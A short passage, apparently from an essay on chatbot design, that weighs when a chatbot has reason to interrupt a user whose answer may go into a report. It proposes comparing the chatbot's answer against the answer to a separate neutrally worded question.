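A user's preference for fewer interruptions also matters less when a mistake would affect other people. In the p-value example, the user's manager hasn't agreed to accept unchecked figures and may make a decision about the sleep remedy based on the report. A chatbot therefore has a better reason to interrupt when the conversation shows that the answer will go into a report than when friends are using it to settle an argument.

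The separate neutral question is probably the least intrusive approach for users who want speed. They might wait a little longer for each reply, but they would see an extra sentence only when the two answers differed or the chatbot was relying only on what they had said. They would also need to know that the software compares the answers, because a short "yes" from a chatbot that doesn't would look the same.
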